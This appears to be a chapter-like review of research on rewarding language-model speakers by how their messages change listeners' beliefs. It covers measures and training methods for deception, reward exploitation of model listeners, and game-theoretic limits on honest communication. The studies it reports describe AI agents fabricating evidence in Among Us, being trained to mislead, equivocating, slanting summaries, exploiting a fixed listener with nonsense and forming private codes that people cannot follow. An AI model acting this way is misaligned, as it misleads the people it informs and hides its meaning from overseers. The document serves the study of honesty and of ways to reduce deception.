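Training made the crewmates' messages more relevant. The messages often named the imposter, and naming a player generally made others more likely to vote against that player. Some gave useful evidence, for example that Player Green was leaving the room where the body lay. But Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates also often made up evidence and said whatever would convince the others.

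In one published discussion, Player Yellow has found Player Purple's body in room (2,0). Player Green first says it doesn't know anything, then, on its second turn, says the body is in room (1,0) and Player Red killed Player Blue. Both the room and the victim are wrong, and Blue is alive and speaks next. Blue and Yellow then accuse Red, who really is the imposter, and the crewmates win. Yellow had already brought up Red, so it's unclear from the transcript how much Green's story mattered.

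The reward allows false messages because it scores the listeners' conclusion, not the grounds for it. Suppose only Red and Green are suspects and a listener is undecided between them. Another crewmate saw Red leaving the room where the body was and is 80 per cent sure Red is the imposter. If the crewmate reports what it saw, the listener's probability for Red rises to 70 per cent. If it claims to have watched Red commit the murder, the probability rises to 95 per cent.

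If Red is the imposter, the speaker earns 0.20 for the true report and 0.45 for the invented one. If Green is the imposter, the speaker loses the same amounts. The speaker is 80 per cent confident that the imposter is Red, so lying more than doubles the expected reward, from 0.12 for the true report to 0.27 for the invented one.

Part of the problem is that this reward is linear in the listener's probability, which favours overconfidence. Under the log score, the speaker in this example would do better to tell the truth. But if the speaker were more than about 85 per cent sure, inventing the murder would earn more even under the log score. A proper score discourages a speaker from making listeners surer than its evidence warrants, but a speaker with good evidence can still earn more by using a false, more persuasive story to make them as sure as that evidence warrants.

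A Bayesian listener would learn to discount claims of having seen the murder, as it would any other exaggeration. The listeners in this experiment seem to have been more credulous, since crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to support others' claims.

The game also gives players little reason to mind false evidence. There is only one imposter, so a successful vote ends the game and nobody relies on the invented story afterward. In other settings the story could do further damage. For example, a detective who finds the right suspect through a fabricated witness statement may then search the wrong house for the weapon.

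It isn't clear that the crewmates' false statements were deliberate. Sarkar and colleagues say that small models may fail to recall details, and they leave open whether larger ones would behave the same way. They consider the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and recommend work on training for truthfulness.

A designer who knows the correct answer and can measure listeners' beliefs can also train a speaker to mislead, by reversing the sign of the speaking reward. The imposters kept the game reward but had their speaking reward reversed, so they gained when crewmates became less sure who the real imposter was. They learned to accuse crewmates in return, in messages that imitated the crewmates' own.

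### Measuring how far a listener has been misled

With its sign reversed, a belief-accuracy reward can also serve as a measure of deception. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, call such a measure belief misalignment. It covers several facts at once. Let φᵢ be 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, let bᵢ be the listener's belief in that fact, and let n be the number of messages from the speaker. Then

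misalignment = (1/n) × [ Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ(end)| − Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ(start)| ]

The result is positive if the listener ends up further from the truth than it started, and negative if it ends up closer. With one fact and one listener, the result is the average *Among Us* speaking reward over messages, with the opposite sign.

The researchers compared it with a measure they call deceptive regret, which adds up every change in the listener's beliefs, in any direction, and divides by the number of messages. This measure has the same limitation as the influence reward, since it counts correcting a mistake as much as causing one.

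In one example, belief misalignment and deceptive regret disagree about whether a seller is honest. A buyer assumes that a house is big, has a garage, a basement and a backyard, and is in a quiet area. The seller truthfully says that it has no garage or basement and confirms the rest, so the buyer ends up with entirely correct beliefs. Belief misalignment is −0.67, which correctly indicates an honest seller. Deceptive regret is 2, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 2.5 in this task, which makes the seller look deceptive.

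The high figure is also partly measurement error. A language model estimated the buyer's beliefs after each message, and its estimates wavered. For example, it recorded the buyer as losing the belief in a backyard before the seller had mentioned one, then regaining it. Only two of the six recorded changes were needed to correct the buyer. Deceptive regret adds up all this wavering, while belief misalignment depends only on the first and last estimates.

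Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 dialogues from four tasks: inviting a buyer to view a house, advising a tired patient, asking for a donation and bargaining over items. Wei and colleagues later used the first two tasks to test their courtroom models. The table gives each measure's correlation with the human ratings.

| Measure | What it scores | Correlation with human ratings |
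|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Net movement of beliefs away from the truth | 0.79 |
| Deceptive regret | Belief change in any direction | 0.74 |
| Deception count | Share of messages judged deceptive | 0.67 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages judged to contain false information | 0.61 |
| Deception rating | Average deceptiveness of messages, from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |

The two measures based on the listener's beliefs came closest to human judgement, which supports measuring a message's effect on the listener. Belief misalignment did better than deceptive regret, but this is weaker evidence for including the truth in the measure. With 60 dialogues, the true correlation behind the measured 0.79 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.87. Many of these speakers also had something to gain by misleading, so large changes in belief may often have been changes for the worse.

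### Training a speaker to mislead less

Abdulhai and colleagues then used belief misalignment as a penalty in the house task. They started from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The table gives averages and standard deviations, with misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that improves the model through new conversations, while KTO trains it on examples marked as good or bad.

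| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 ± 0.21 | 0.42 ± 0.09 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 ± 0.21 | 0.49 ± 0.15 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.22 |
| KTO for task reward only | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.44 ± 0.22 |
| KTO for task reward and low misalignment | 0.41 ± 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.20 |
| PPO for low misalignment | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.11 ± 0.21 |

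Misalignment was 0.49 for the instruction-tuned model and fell to 0.11 with PPO. Instructing a model to be honest was much less reliable. A larger Llama model had a misalignment score of 0.75 when told to be truthful and 0.67 without that instruction.

The researchers say that PPO achieved this without a significant sacrifice in task performance, but its task reward was about a quarter lower than the instruction-tuned model's (0.40 versus 0.53). The standard deviations are large, but they measure how much individual results vary, not how uncertain the averages are. If the averages cover the roughly 2,400 dialogues held back for testing, each is accurate to within about 0.01, so the gap is real. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the instruction-tuned model would outscore the PPO model in only about 65 per cent of single-dialogue comparisons.

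Honesty may not have caused the loss in task reward. The model trained with KTO only for task performance also ended at 0.40, so something in the training itself may have lowered the reward. Supervised training on filtered dialogues cut misalignment from 0.42 to 0.25 without lowering task reward. Some loss may still be unavoidable, because an honest seller will lose buyers who would have visited the house only because of a false belief about it.

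The rescaling makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret. In the house task, the original scores mostly ran from −1 to 0.5. If the researchers rescaled that range evenly, a buyer whose beliefs stayed the same would score about 0.67. A score of 0.49 would then mean that the average buyer's beliefs moved somewhat closer to the truth, and 0.11 that they moved much closer. The 78 per cent fall in the score is therefore good evidence that buyers were better informed, but it doesn't mean that 78 per cent of the deception disappeared.

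### Scoring beliefs about the evidence

A seller in the house task talks mainly about the five features that the measure covers, so a false claim that the buyer believes usually raises the penalty. In *Among Us*, the speaking reward covers only beliefs about the imposter's identity. One way to discourage invented evidence would be to score listeners' beliefs about the evidence too, using the program's log of where everyone was and what they could see.

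In the earlier example, the program could also ask the listener whether anyone saw the murder. Suppose the invented account raises the listener's probability for this from 10 to 90 per cent, although nobody saw it. The speaker then loses 0.8 on that question. If the question has weight w, the invented account earns 0.27 − 0.8w on average, while the true report still earns 0.12 as long as it leaves this belief unchanged. The true report therefore earns more once w exceeds about 0.19.

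A speaker could still invent a fact that nobody asks about. The designer could prevent this by choosing the questions after the message is sent, based on its claims. But outside games, few conversations have a complete log to check the answers against. Scoring many facts also gives the speaker a reason to report things that don't matter, as the belief speaker did in the experiments by Sumers and colleagues. When a message can have only 20 tokens, this would leave less room for the facts that do matter.

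### Penalising false statements

A more direct fix is to check the messages and subtract a penalty from the speaker's reward for each false claim. With one listener, the penalty in the example would have to exceed 0.15, the difference between 0.27 and 0.12. But the speaking reward adds up the beliefs of all living crewmates, so with three listeners who respond the same way, the penalty would have to exceed 0.45. A penalty that deters false claims in a small group may therefore be too small for a large one.

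The courtroom penalty worked less well against distortion than against coercion, and Wei and colleagues found that it didn't significantly improve the models' ability to recognise their own fabrications. A model can learn to make fewer risky claims without getting better at telling which claims are false, so it will probably still make some honest mistakes.

The penalty also leaves a speaker free to mislead without saying anything false, and language models often seem to do this. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of *Among Us* between Llama 3.2 models that followed instructions and received no belief reward. Another language model classed 91.2 per cent of the deceptive messages as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads but is technically true. It classed 2.2 per cent as outright falsehoods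 and 0.7 per cent as concealment. The rest were missing or impossible to classify.

A check for false statements would miss nearly all of these. The share of equivocation may be overestimated, though, since an honest player who saw very little would also sound vague. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training may contribute by penalising open falsehoods and rewarding hedged answers. That is plausible, but they tested only one model and didn't compare versions of it with and without that training.

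Models can also slant a summary while including every fact. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three facts for a decision and three against it. Each model summarised the facts once as a neutral adviser and once for an institution with a goal, such as signing up more customers.

The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. Even in the most selective model, the effect amounted to about one fact in every eleven scenarios. But when they had a goal, all the models put favourable facts earlier and described the facts in more favourable language. A maximum cost of $8,900, for example, might become "just $8,900". Giannouris and colleagues analysed only the text, so they don't establish how much this slant would change readers' minds.

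### Omissions and misleading truths

Measuring the listener's beliefs can detect some misleading messages that a statement check would miss. The car owner's answer about the inspection is true, so it would pass a statement check. But with the same changes in belief as before, the buyer moves 0.2 closer to the truth about the inspection and 0.3 further from it about the engine. Belief misalignment is therefore 0.1, which counts against the owner.

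The measure can also disagree with a statement check in the other direction. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, so the buyer wrongly assumes it has many bedrooms. Another seller falsely says that a small house is big, and the buyer correctly concludes that it has many bedrooms. The researchers left such connections between facts out of their experiments.

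The published example of deception by omission is less convincing than the principle. A charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children and has no team of staff and volunteers. None of the messages counts as deceptive, but belief misalignment is 0.25. According to the published estimates, the donor was wrong about both facts before the conversation and still wrong afterwards, so these errors added nothing to the score. The whole increase came from two other beliefs. One was that the charity was not planning a community kitchen, although the charity worker had talked about the kitchen throughout.

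Their example of misleading hedges has a similar problem. In that scenario, cutting out carbohydrates boosts energy, but the nutritionist gives a vague answer about it and the patient ends up believing that it doesn't. But the estimated belief had already changed after the nutritionist's first message, which was only about protein. At that point the estimates matched the list of things the patient wanted to do, so the model may have estimated the patient's preferences instead of the patient's beliefs. The correlation with human ratings suggests the measure works reasonably well on average, but these two scores aren't good evidence that it detected the omission or the hedge.

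The charity example also points to a more general problem, which is that belief misalignment measures change. A speaker who leaves a false belief in place scores zero, the same as one who had nothing to correct, so the measure misses this kind of omission when used to test for deception. Using it as a training reward still discourages the omission, because correcting the false belief would earn more.

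Slanted wording is harder to detect. Someone who reads "just $8,900" knows the correct cost and would answer factual questions correctly. The designer would have to ask about judgements the reader forms from the facts, such as whether the product is affordable, and many of these have no agreed answer.

### Waiting until the facts are out

When the right answer isn't known at the time of the conversation, a designer can wait for events to reveal it. The designer then has to compare the listener's earlier belief with the facts, or ask the listener to judge the advice again with hindsight. The listener's belief after the answer is revealed would be useless as a score, because the listener would know the truth whatever the speaker had said.

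*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the second approach to train shopping assistants. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. In ordinary training from feedback, a simulated customer made a decision and immediately rated the conversation. In the new method, the customer rated the conversation only after a language model had simulated what happened next, such as whether the product met the customer's needs. The simulation could run without access to the conversation, so the assistant couldn't improve its rating by making the outcome sound better than it was.

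In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three options had it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. The researchers tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people. A participant's utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it was between 0 and 1, and was higher when the price was closer to that of the cheapest suitable option.

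| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied at first, so immediate ratings gave little sign of which assistant had misled them. The assistant trained with hindsight also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, although its training had covered only shopping.

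This method scores the customer's satisfaction, not their beliefs, so it discourages a false claim only if it affects an outcome the customer later sees. In the human study, only people who bought something learned whether it met their needs, so an assistant that wrongly put someone off a suitable product would have escaped a bad rating. Liang and colleagues also tried a version of the training in which the simulated customer received all the information afterwards, which would also expose this kind of mistake.

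Hindsight would do little about invented evidence in *Among Us* if it revealed only the imposter's identity. The players who voted out Red would learn that they had been right, so Green's story would look like good advice. To rate the story fairly, they would also need the log, which would show that Blue was alive and that the body was in a different room.

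## Can a speaker earn the reward by exploiting the listener model?

A speaker trained with a neural network in place of human listeners learns to say whatever changes the network's beliefs, but the same messages may not change a person's beliefs.

A speaker can earn the reward by finding messages that a fixed listener misjudges. If the listener learns alongside the speaker, the two can also settle on a code that nobody else understands.

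### Finding a fixed listener's mistakes

*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) showed that training a speaker with a fixed listener can fail badly. The speaker saw three pictures of coloured shapes and described one for the listener to pick out. The listener had already been trained on ordinary descriptions such as "blue circle", and the speaker's reward was the log probability the listener gave to the right picture. One speaker could use only the 15 tokens found in those descriptions, while another could use all 51,000 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model.

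The table shows how they did on new games, where guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

| Speaker's vocabulary | Correct picks, training listener | Correct picks, separately trained listener | Speaker's tokens found in ordinary descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

A test on new games with the same listener would have made the second speaker look better, even though its messages were mostly nonsense that happened to work on one network.

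Wang and colleagues traced the problem to overconfidence. A listener that receives meaningless tokens should give each picture a probability of about a third, but this one was nearly certain of its answer. With so many possible strings, some will make the listener certain of the right picture, and the speaker can learn to send those. The log score doesn't prevent this, because the speaker knows the right answer and earns the most by making the listener certain of it.

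Averaging the probabilities of up to 30 listeners, each trained on different data and from a different random start, gave better results. Suppose "blue circle" makes every listener 90 per cent sure of the right picture, while a nonsense string makes one listener 98 per cent sure. If the speaker is scored by that listener alone, the nonsense gets −0.03 bits and the description gets −0.15, so the speaker does better with nonsense. But if two more listeners respond to the nonsense by giving 98 per cent to one of the other two pictures, a different one each, and 1 per cent to the right one, the average for the right picture falls to 33 per cent. The nonsense then scores −1.58 bits, while the description still scores −0.15.

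As the number of listeners grew, the gap between training listeners and new ones narrowed. With 30 listeners, 48 per cent of the speaker's tokens came from ordinary descriptions. The researchers also tried to make several listeners from one by randomly switching off parts of its network, but this didn't help, probably because the variants made the same mistakes.

Those speakers were small networks that learned to write from scratch. Speakers built from language models start out fluent, and designers often penalise them for moving far from their starting point, so outright nonsense is less likely, though milder forms of the problem remain. In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, Chaudhuri and Ghosh (2026) gave several copies of a vision-language model one view each of the same scene. Each copy wrote a message, and another copy, which was frozen and saw no images, used the messages to answer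 a multiple-choice question. The speakers' reward was the probability this listener gave to the correct answer.

The researchers tested the trained speakers with the listener that supplied the reward and with one that reasoned in writing before it answered. In one comparison, a method that gave each speaker extra credit for its own message raised accuracy from 31.3 to 32.9 per cent with the first listener but lowered it from 32.2 to 31.5 per cent with the second. A method that gave all speakers the same reward did better with both, reaching 34.3 and 35.3 per cent. Each figure is uncertain by nearly two points, so the first method's gain may be due to chance. The second method's gains are more convincing, but both listeners were the same network with different instructions, which makes this an easier test than the one Wang and colleagues used.

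Speakers also learned to write more. Chaudhuri and Ghosh asked for at most 60 words but didn't penalise longer messages, and four of their eight training methods produced messages averaging more than 100 words. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, summaries written for a fixed listener grew from about half the length of the original passage to more than 70 per cent. When the researchers penalised length heavily, the speaker dropped words such as "the" and "of". A long message may well inform the listener, but a reward based only on the final belief doesn't account for the time the message takes to read.

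### Private codes

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) compared fixed listeners with listeners that learned alongside the speaker, then tested the speakers with human listeners. The speaker described one of two similar cartoon scenes, and the listener had to identify which one. The fixed listeners had learned beforehand from captions written by people.

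The table gives the share of correct picks on difficult pairs of pictures, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The last two speakers drew 20 captions from a fixed captioning model and learned only which one to send.

| Speaker | Listener that learned with it | People | People, when the speaker had trained with the fixed listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward alone | 98% | 50% | Not tested |
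| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% | Not applicable |
| Captioning model, then trained on reward | 82% | 62% | Not tested |
| The same, with a penalty for drift | 79% | 69% | 75% |
| Captioning and reward at the same time | 94% | 71% | 68% |
| Chooses a caption directly | 92% | 81% | 86% |
| Chooses a caption by predicting the listener | 83% | 86% | 87% |

The speaker that did best with its own partner was useless to people. Training with the fixed listener gave better results with people in three of the four cases, but each human figure is based on about 400 judgements, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Even then, the fixed listener's accuracy overestimated people's. It picked the right scene 93 per cent of the time for the speaker that chose captions directly, compared with 86 per cent for people.

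A private code can develop even when every message is true and in good English. Lazaridou and colleagues let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. When the speaker learned only which caption to choose, its partner picked the right picture 88 per cent of the time and people did so 92 per cent of the time. When both agents could also change how they processed the pictures, the partner's accuracy rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88 per cent.

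In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess which one it meant, but the speaker's partner picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence for something more specific, such as a yellow hat, or even for the brightness of the picture.

When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the *Among Us* crewmates at once, the crewmates sometimes stopped talking and sent blank lines. Only the imposter still spoke, so they voted out whoever said anything. In other runs they stayed in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. These tricks won nearly every game at first. They also produced correct beliefs about the imposter, so a belief-accuracy reward doesn't discourage them. But they would fail if the imposter knew the trick or if a crewmate had not learned it.

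Sarkar and colleagues solved this by freezing one crewmate after it had learned to identify the imposter. Since this crewmate didn't adapt to the others' new conventions, breaking them no longer gave the imposter away.

Later work suggests that private codes can also develop outside small networks and pairs of agents. A language model that reasons in writing is in a sense its own listener, because it reads its reasoning to produce an answer. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small models on school mathematics problems. In some runs, the models learned by reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer, and in others they imitated worked solutions. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it would lead to.

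For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned through reinforcement was harder to follow than reasoning learned by imitation. Models from separate reinforcement runs also had more trouble following one another's reasoning than models from separate imitation runs did, even when they started from the same model, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. Qwen showed no such drift. It could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour, though they tested only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on one set of problems.

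Pressure to be brief can also produce new codes. *GlossoGen* (2026) describes language-model agents that develop novel languages when they hold different information and have little time to share it. This is fine if the listener is there while the code develops. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained a speaker to be understood in few words and had it play repeated games with people. Its messages became shorter as each game went on, and people understood them more often. Someone who joined at the end would probably have found the messages harder to follow.

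### Models as stand-ins for people

Even a listener with no private code may change its mind for different reasons than a person would. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* tested this with 3,016 pairs of replies from an online forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. In each pair, only one reply had changed the poster's mind. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

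The models were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Their agreement with the posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement may be because individual people are hard to predict, and the study doesn't report how well other people would have done. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so they seem to share tendencies that people lack. New material made a reply more persuasive to people but less persuasive to models. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded people 42 per cent of the time and models 24 per cent of the time, although there were only about 60 such replies.

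A speaker rewarded through such a listener would have an incentive to repeat the listener's own topics and cite credentials, whether or not this works on people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* that appeals to authority were associated with slightly less persuasion, both when GPT-5 argued with people and in a larger set of earlier debates.

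They also asked people to rate their belief from 0 to 100 after every message. About half hardly changed their ratings. The rest changed them a lot early on, then moved part of the way back. A language model rated how human these conversations and belief reports looked, giving real people 80 out of 100, an ordinary language-model listener 65, and a listener whose beliefs were stored in a Bayesian network 81. The network links related beliefs and updates their probabilities by explicit rules. Because the judge was also a language model, its ratings may share the ordinary listener's errors about what looks human. A more direct problem is that the ordinary listener moved towards a naive persuader's position, while the Bayesian network listener moved slightly away from it. The choice of listener also changed which persuader models ranked highest.

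Making a listener model more rational doesn't necessarily make it respond more like a person. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), people and OpenAI's o3 model persuaded human listeners far more often than the same information would have persuaded a rational program.

An imperfect listener model can still train a useful speaker. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a speaker model to describe objects in photographs. Its reward depended on where a listener model predicted a person would look, based on nearly 17,000 recordings of people's gaze as they heard a description. People's success at finding the object rose from 75 per cent to as much as 80, while descriptions shrank from 15.4 words to as few as 4.0. Ordinary listener models raised success further, to as much as 86 per cent, but descriptions grew to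 as many as 24.4 words. Imperfect listener models work better for this task than for persuasion, because the person can check the description against the photograph.

### Ways to read a belief

The simplest way to measure a listener's belief is to ask for a probability, as Moore and colleagues did with people and Wei and colleagues did with their model juror. The speaker can then try to change the reported number without changing the belief. If a juror copies the figure that a prosecutor dictates, the prosecutor's reward rises even if the argument hasn't convinced the juror.

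With a model listener, the program can instead read the network's answer probabilities, as Sarkar and colleagues did with votes and the PROBE-RPO method does with yes/no questions. This prevents the speaker from dictating a number for the listener to write, but Wang and colleagues' speaker exploited the same kind of probabilities with nonsense. The probabilities also depend on how the program prompts the listener. Chaudhuri and Ghosh gave the same listener the same messages twice and changed only whether it saw the answer options while it reasoned. Its accuracy was nearly the same, at 34.7 and 34.4 per cent, but it gave a different answer to 42 per cent of the questions. A speaker could learn messages that work for only one version of the prompt.

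A judge model can infer the listener's belief from the conversation, as in Abdulhai and colleagues' measure of deception, even when the designer has no access to the listener's network. But the judge also reads the speaker's messages, so the speaker may learn to write what looks convincing to the judge. The judge's point of view also affects its estimates. When the eight models in the forum study predicted the poster's reaction as observers instead of playing the poster, all of them became less likely to judge that a reply had worked. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, cases where it wrongly judged that the poster's mind had changed fell from 38 to 9 per cent of all judgements, while cases where it missed a real change rose from 8 to 38 per cent.

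Observing a listener's decision avoids asking about its beliefs, but a speaker can change the decision without changing the belief, by applying pressure or making one option seem more attractive. With two options, a listener that has learned nothing is still right half the time. Chaudhuri and Ghosh compared a reward for correct choices with a reward for the probability of the correct answer. Rewarding correct choices led to 32.9 per cent accuracy with both listeners. Rewarding probability led to 30.7 per cent with the listener that supplied the reward and 34.7 per cent with the one that reasoned first, so neither reward was clearly better.

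### How much the remedies help

Using several listeners works when they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues' listeners disagreed about nonsense, but the language models in the forum study tended to agree with one another where they differed from people. Averaging their judgments would probably leave much of that error.

Training with varied listeners also makes a speaker better at whatever it is rewarded for. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, speakers trained with listeners that updated their beliefs in different ways changed beliefs more on new cases than speakers trained only with Bayesian listeners. They learned to anticipate objections and handle weak evidence more carefully. If speakers are rewarded for shifting beliefs, the same training could make a misleading speaker more effective.

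Testing a speaker with a listener not used in training can reveal overfitting but doesn't prevent it. The new listener needs different training data from the original listener, and preferably a different underlying model. If the designer keeps choosing whichever speaker does best with the new listener, that listener gradually becomes part of the training too.

Designers can also limit how far a speaker drifts from ordinary language, usually with a penalty based on KL divergence from the original model. In Lazaridou and colleagues' experiments, this raised people's success from 62 to 69 per cent, still below the 78 per cent of the captioning model that had never trained on reward. Choosing among captions from an unchanged model worked better than the penalty. Sarkar and colleagues found that the penalty needed careful tuning, and their crewmates soon produced random tokens when it was too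 weak. Neither method would prevent "Mike has a hat" or an invented confession, because both are ordinary English.

Sullivan and Koller prove that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can earn. They measure drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model, which becomes infinite if the model never gives an answer that people sometimes give. To earn the highest possible reward, a model must leave out such answers and always give the one most likely to be correct. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can occur entirely in the answers, so the proof doesn't show that a successful model must reason in a way people can't read.

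The usual penalty measures the divergence in the other direction, from the trained model to the original. If the original model gives the right answer 10 per cent of the time, always giving it produces a divergence of log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, so the trained model can still earn the best reward under a limit above that. A tighter limit lowers the reward it can earn, and Sullivan and Koller cite some evidence of this in practice. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, mixed English and Chinese, and a penalty for mixing them made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance.

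Tests with people are the most direct check, and they revealed private codes that didn't show up in the training listener's scores. Whether such a test catches a misleading speaker depends on what it measures. In the picture games, people had to find the right picture, so a misleading description counted as a failure. A speaker that fools both the model and the people will pass a test that measures only whether people were persuaded.

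## What happens when speaker and listener want different things?

Even a listener with no weaknesses to exploit can learn only a limited amount from a speaker with different aims. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied cheap talk between a speaker who knows the state and a Bayesian listener who doesn't. They proved that the speaker can convey less information in equilibrium as the speaker's and listener's interests move apart. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues note in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) that no informative equilibrium exists if those interests are too far apart.

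### How much a biased speaker can say

In the standard example, the state t is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener chooses a number a and loses (a − t)². The speaker loses (a − t − b)², so it wants the listener's number to exceed the truth by a fixed amount b, the bias. A manager who knows what a project needs but wants a slightly larger budget from head office might be in this position.

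Suppose b is 0.1. Exact honesty can't last, because if the listener believed every report, the speaker would report 0.6 when the state was 0.5. A listener who knew this would subtract 0.1, the speaker would add more to compensate, and precise numbers would lose their meaning.

Vague messages can survive, though. Suppose the speaker says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at c. The listener's best answer is the middle of the range, so c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". For the speaker to respect the line, it must be indifferent between the two answers when the state is exactly c. It then wants the listener to choose c + 0.1, so this number must be equally far from both answers:

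(c + 0.1) − c/2 = (1 + c)/2 − (c + 0.1)

This gives c = 0.3. The listener answers 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". The speaker prefers 0.15 in any state below 0.3 and 0.65 in any state above it, so it never gains by using the wrong word. The two words carry 0.88 bits, and they cut the listener's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031.

The speaker's average loss also falls, from 0.093 to 0.041. It would be only 0.01 if the speaker could commit to reporting the exact state, but the speaker can't make that commitment in cheap talk.

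With more messages, the same condition makes each range wider than the one below it by 4b. N ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, which limits how many messages the speaker can use.

| Bias | Most messages in equilibrium | Information | Listener's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.55 bits | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.40 bits | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.88 bits | 0.031 |
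| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.083 |

### How an auxiliary reward changes the bias

An auxiliary reward changes what the speaker wants, so its weight against the task reward affects how much the speaker can credibly say. Suppose a designer adds a belief-accuracy reward with weight w, based on the squared error of the listener's estimate. The speaker now loses

(a − t − b)² + w(a − t)²

which is smallest when a = t + b/(1 + w). The speaker therefore behaves as if its bias were b/(1 + w). With a bias of 0.1, a weight of 1 makes room for a third message and a weight of 9 makes room for seven. A speaker with a bias of 0.3 can convey nothing on its own, but any weight above 0.2 brings the bias under 0.25 and makes some communication possible. No finite weight removes the bias completely.

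A belief-shift reward for raising the listener's estimate increases the speaker's bias instead. Adding w × a to the speaker's reward moves its ideal answer from t + b to t + b + w/2. If the bias was 0.1, a weight of 0.3 raises it to 0.25, and the listener stops learning from the speaker. The speaker can't increase its average reward from this term, because a Bayesian listener's estimate averages 0.5 however the speaker communicates. A reward for lowering the estimate, with a weight of 0.2, would exactly cancel the original bias, but the designer would have to know the bias to choose that weight.

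The influence reward is larger for rarer messages, and in this example the rarer message is "low", which the speaker is reluctant to send. At a weight of 0.05 per bit, the dividing line moves from 0.30 to about 0.37 and the listener's loss falls to 0.025. Even a speaker with a bias of 0.3 could then say "low" credibly in states below about 0.15. In the apple example, the rare message was the false alarm, and the same reward encouraged lying. So when interests conflict, an influence reward can make a speaker more or less honest, depending on which message is rare.

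### Learning agents with conflicting targets

These results are about equilibria, which agents that learn by trial and error may never reach. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested such agents in a game played on a circle. The speaker and the listener each have a target on the circle, b degrees apart. The speaker sees its own target and sends one symbol. The listener, who sees neither target, then picks a point on the circle. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. When b is 0°, the agents want the same thing, and when b is 180°, anything one gains the other loses. Without communication, each is off by 90° on average.

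The agents trained on these losses alone, with no reward for communicating. At each of seven levels of conflict, the researchers tried 100 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the lowest combined loss. That loss rose steadily as the conflict increased. The agents communicated at the lower levels, but at 120° they transferred very little information, and did so erratically, and at 180° they transferred none.

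Earlier work had suggested that agents with conflicting interests wouldn't learn to communicate without an extra incentive. This experiment shows that they can when the conflict is partial, but the result comes from the best of 100 settings, so it is little evidence of how often they would.

When the messages were symbols, both agents usually gained, though the listener gained somewhat more. The combined loss was lower when the messages were real numbers, but the speaker did not always benefit from communicating. In the best runs with targets 120° and 150° apart, the listener found its own target almost exactly, while the speaker's loss was close to the full distance between the targets. The speaker had apparently not learned to withhold information, since sending the same message every time would have held its loss to 90°.

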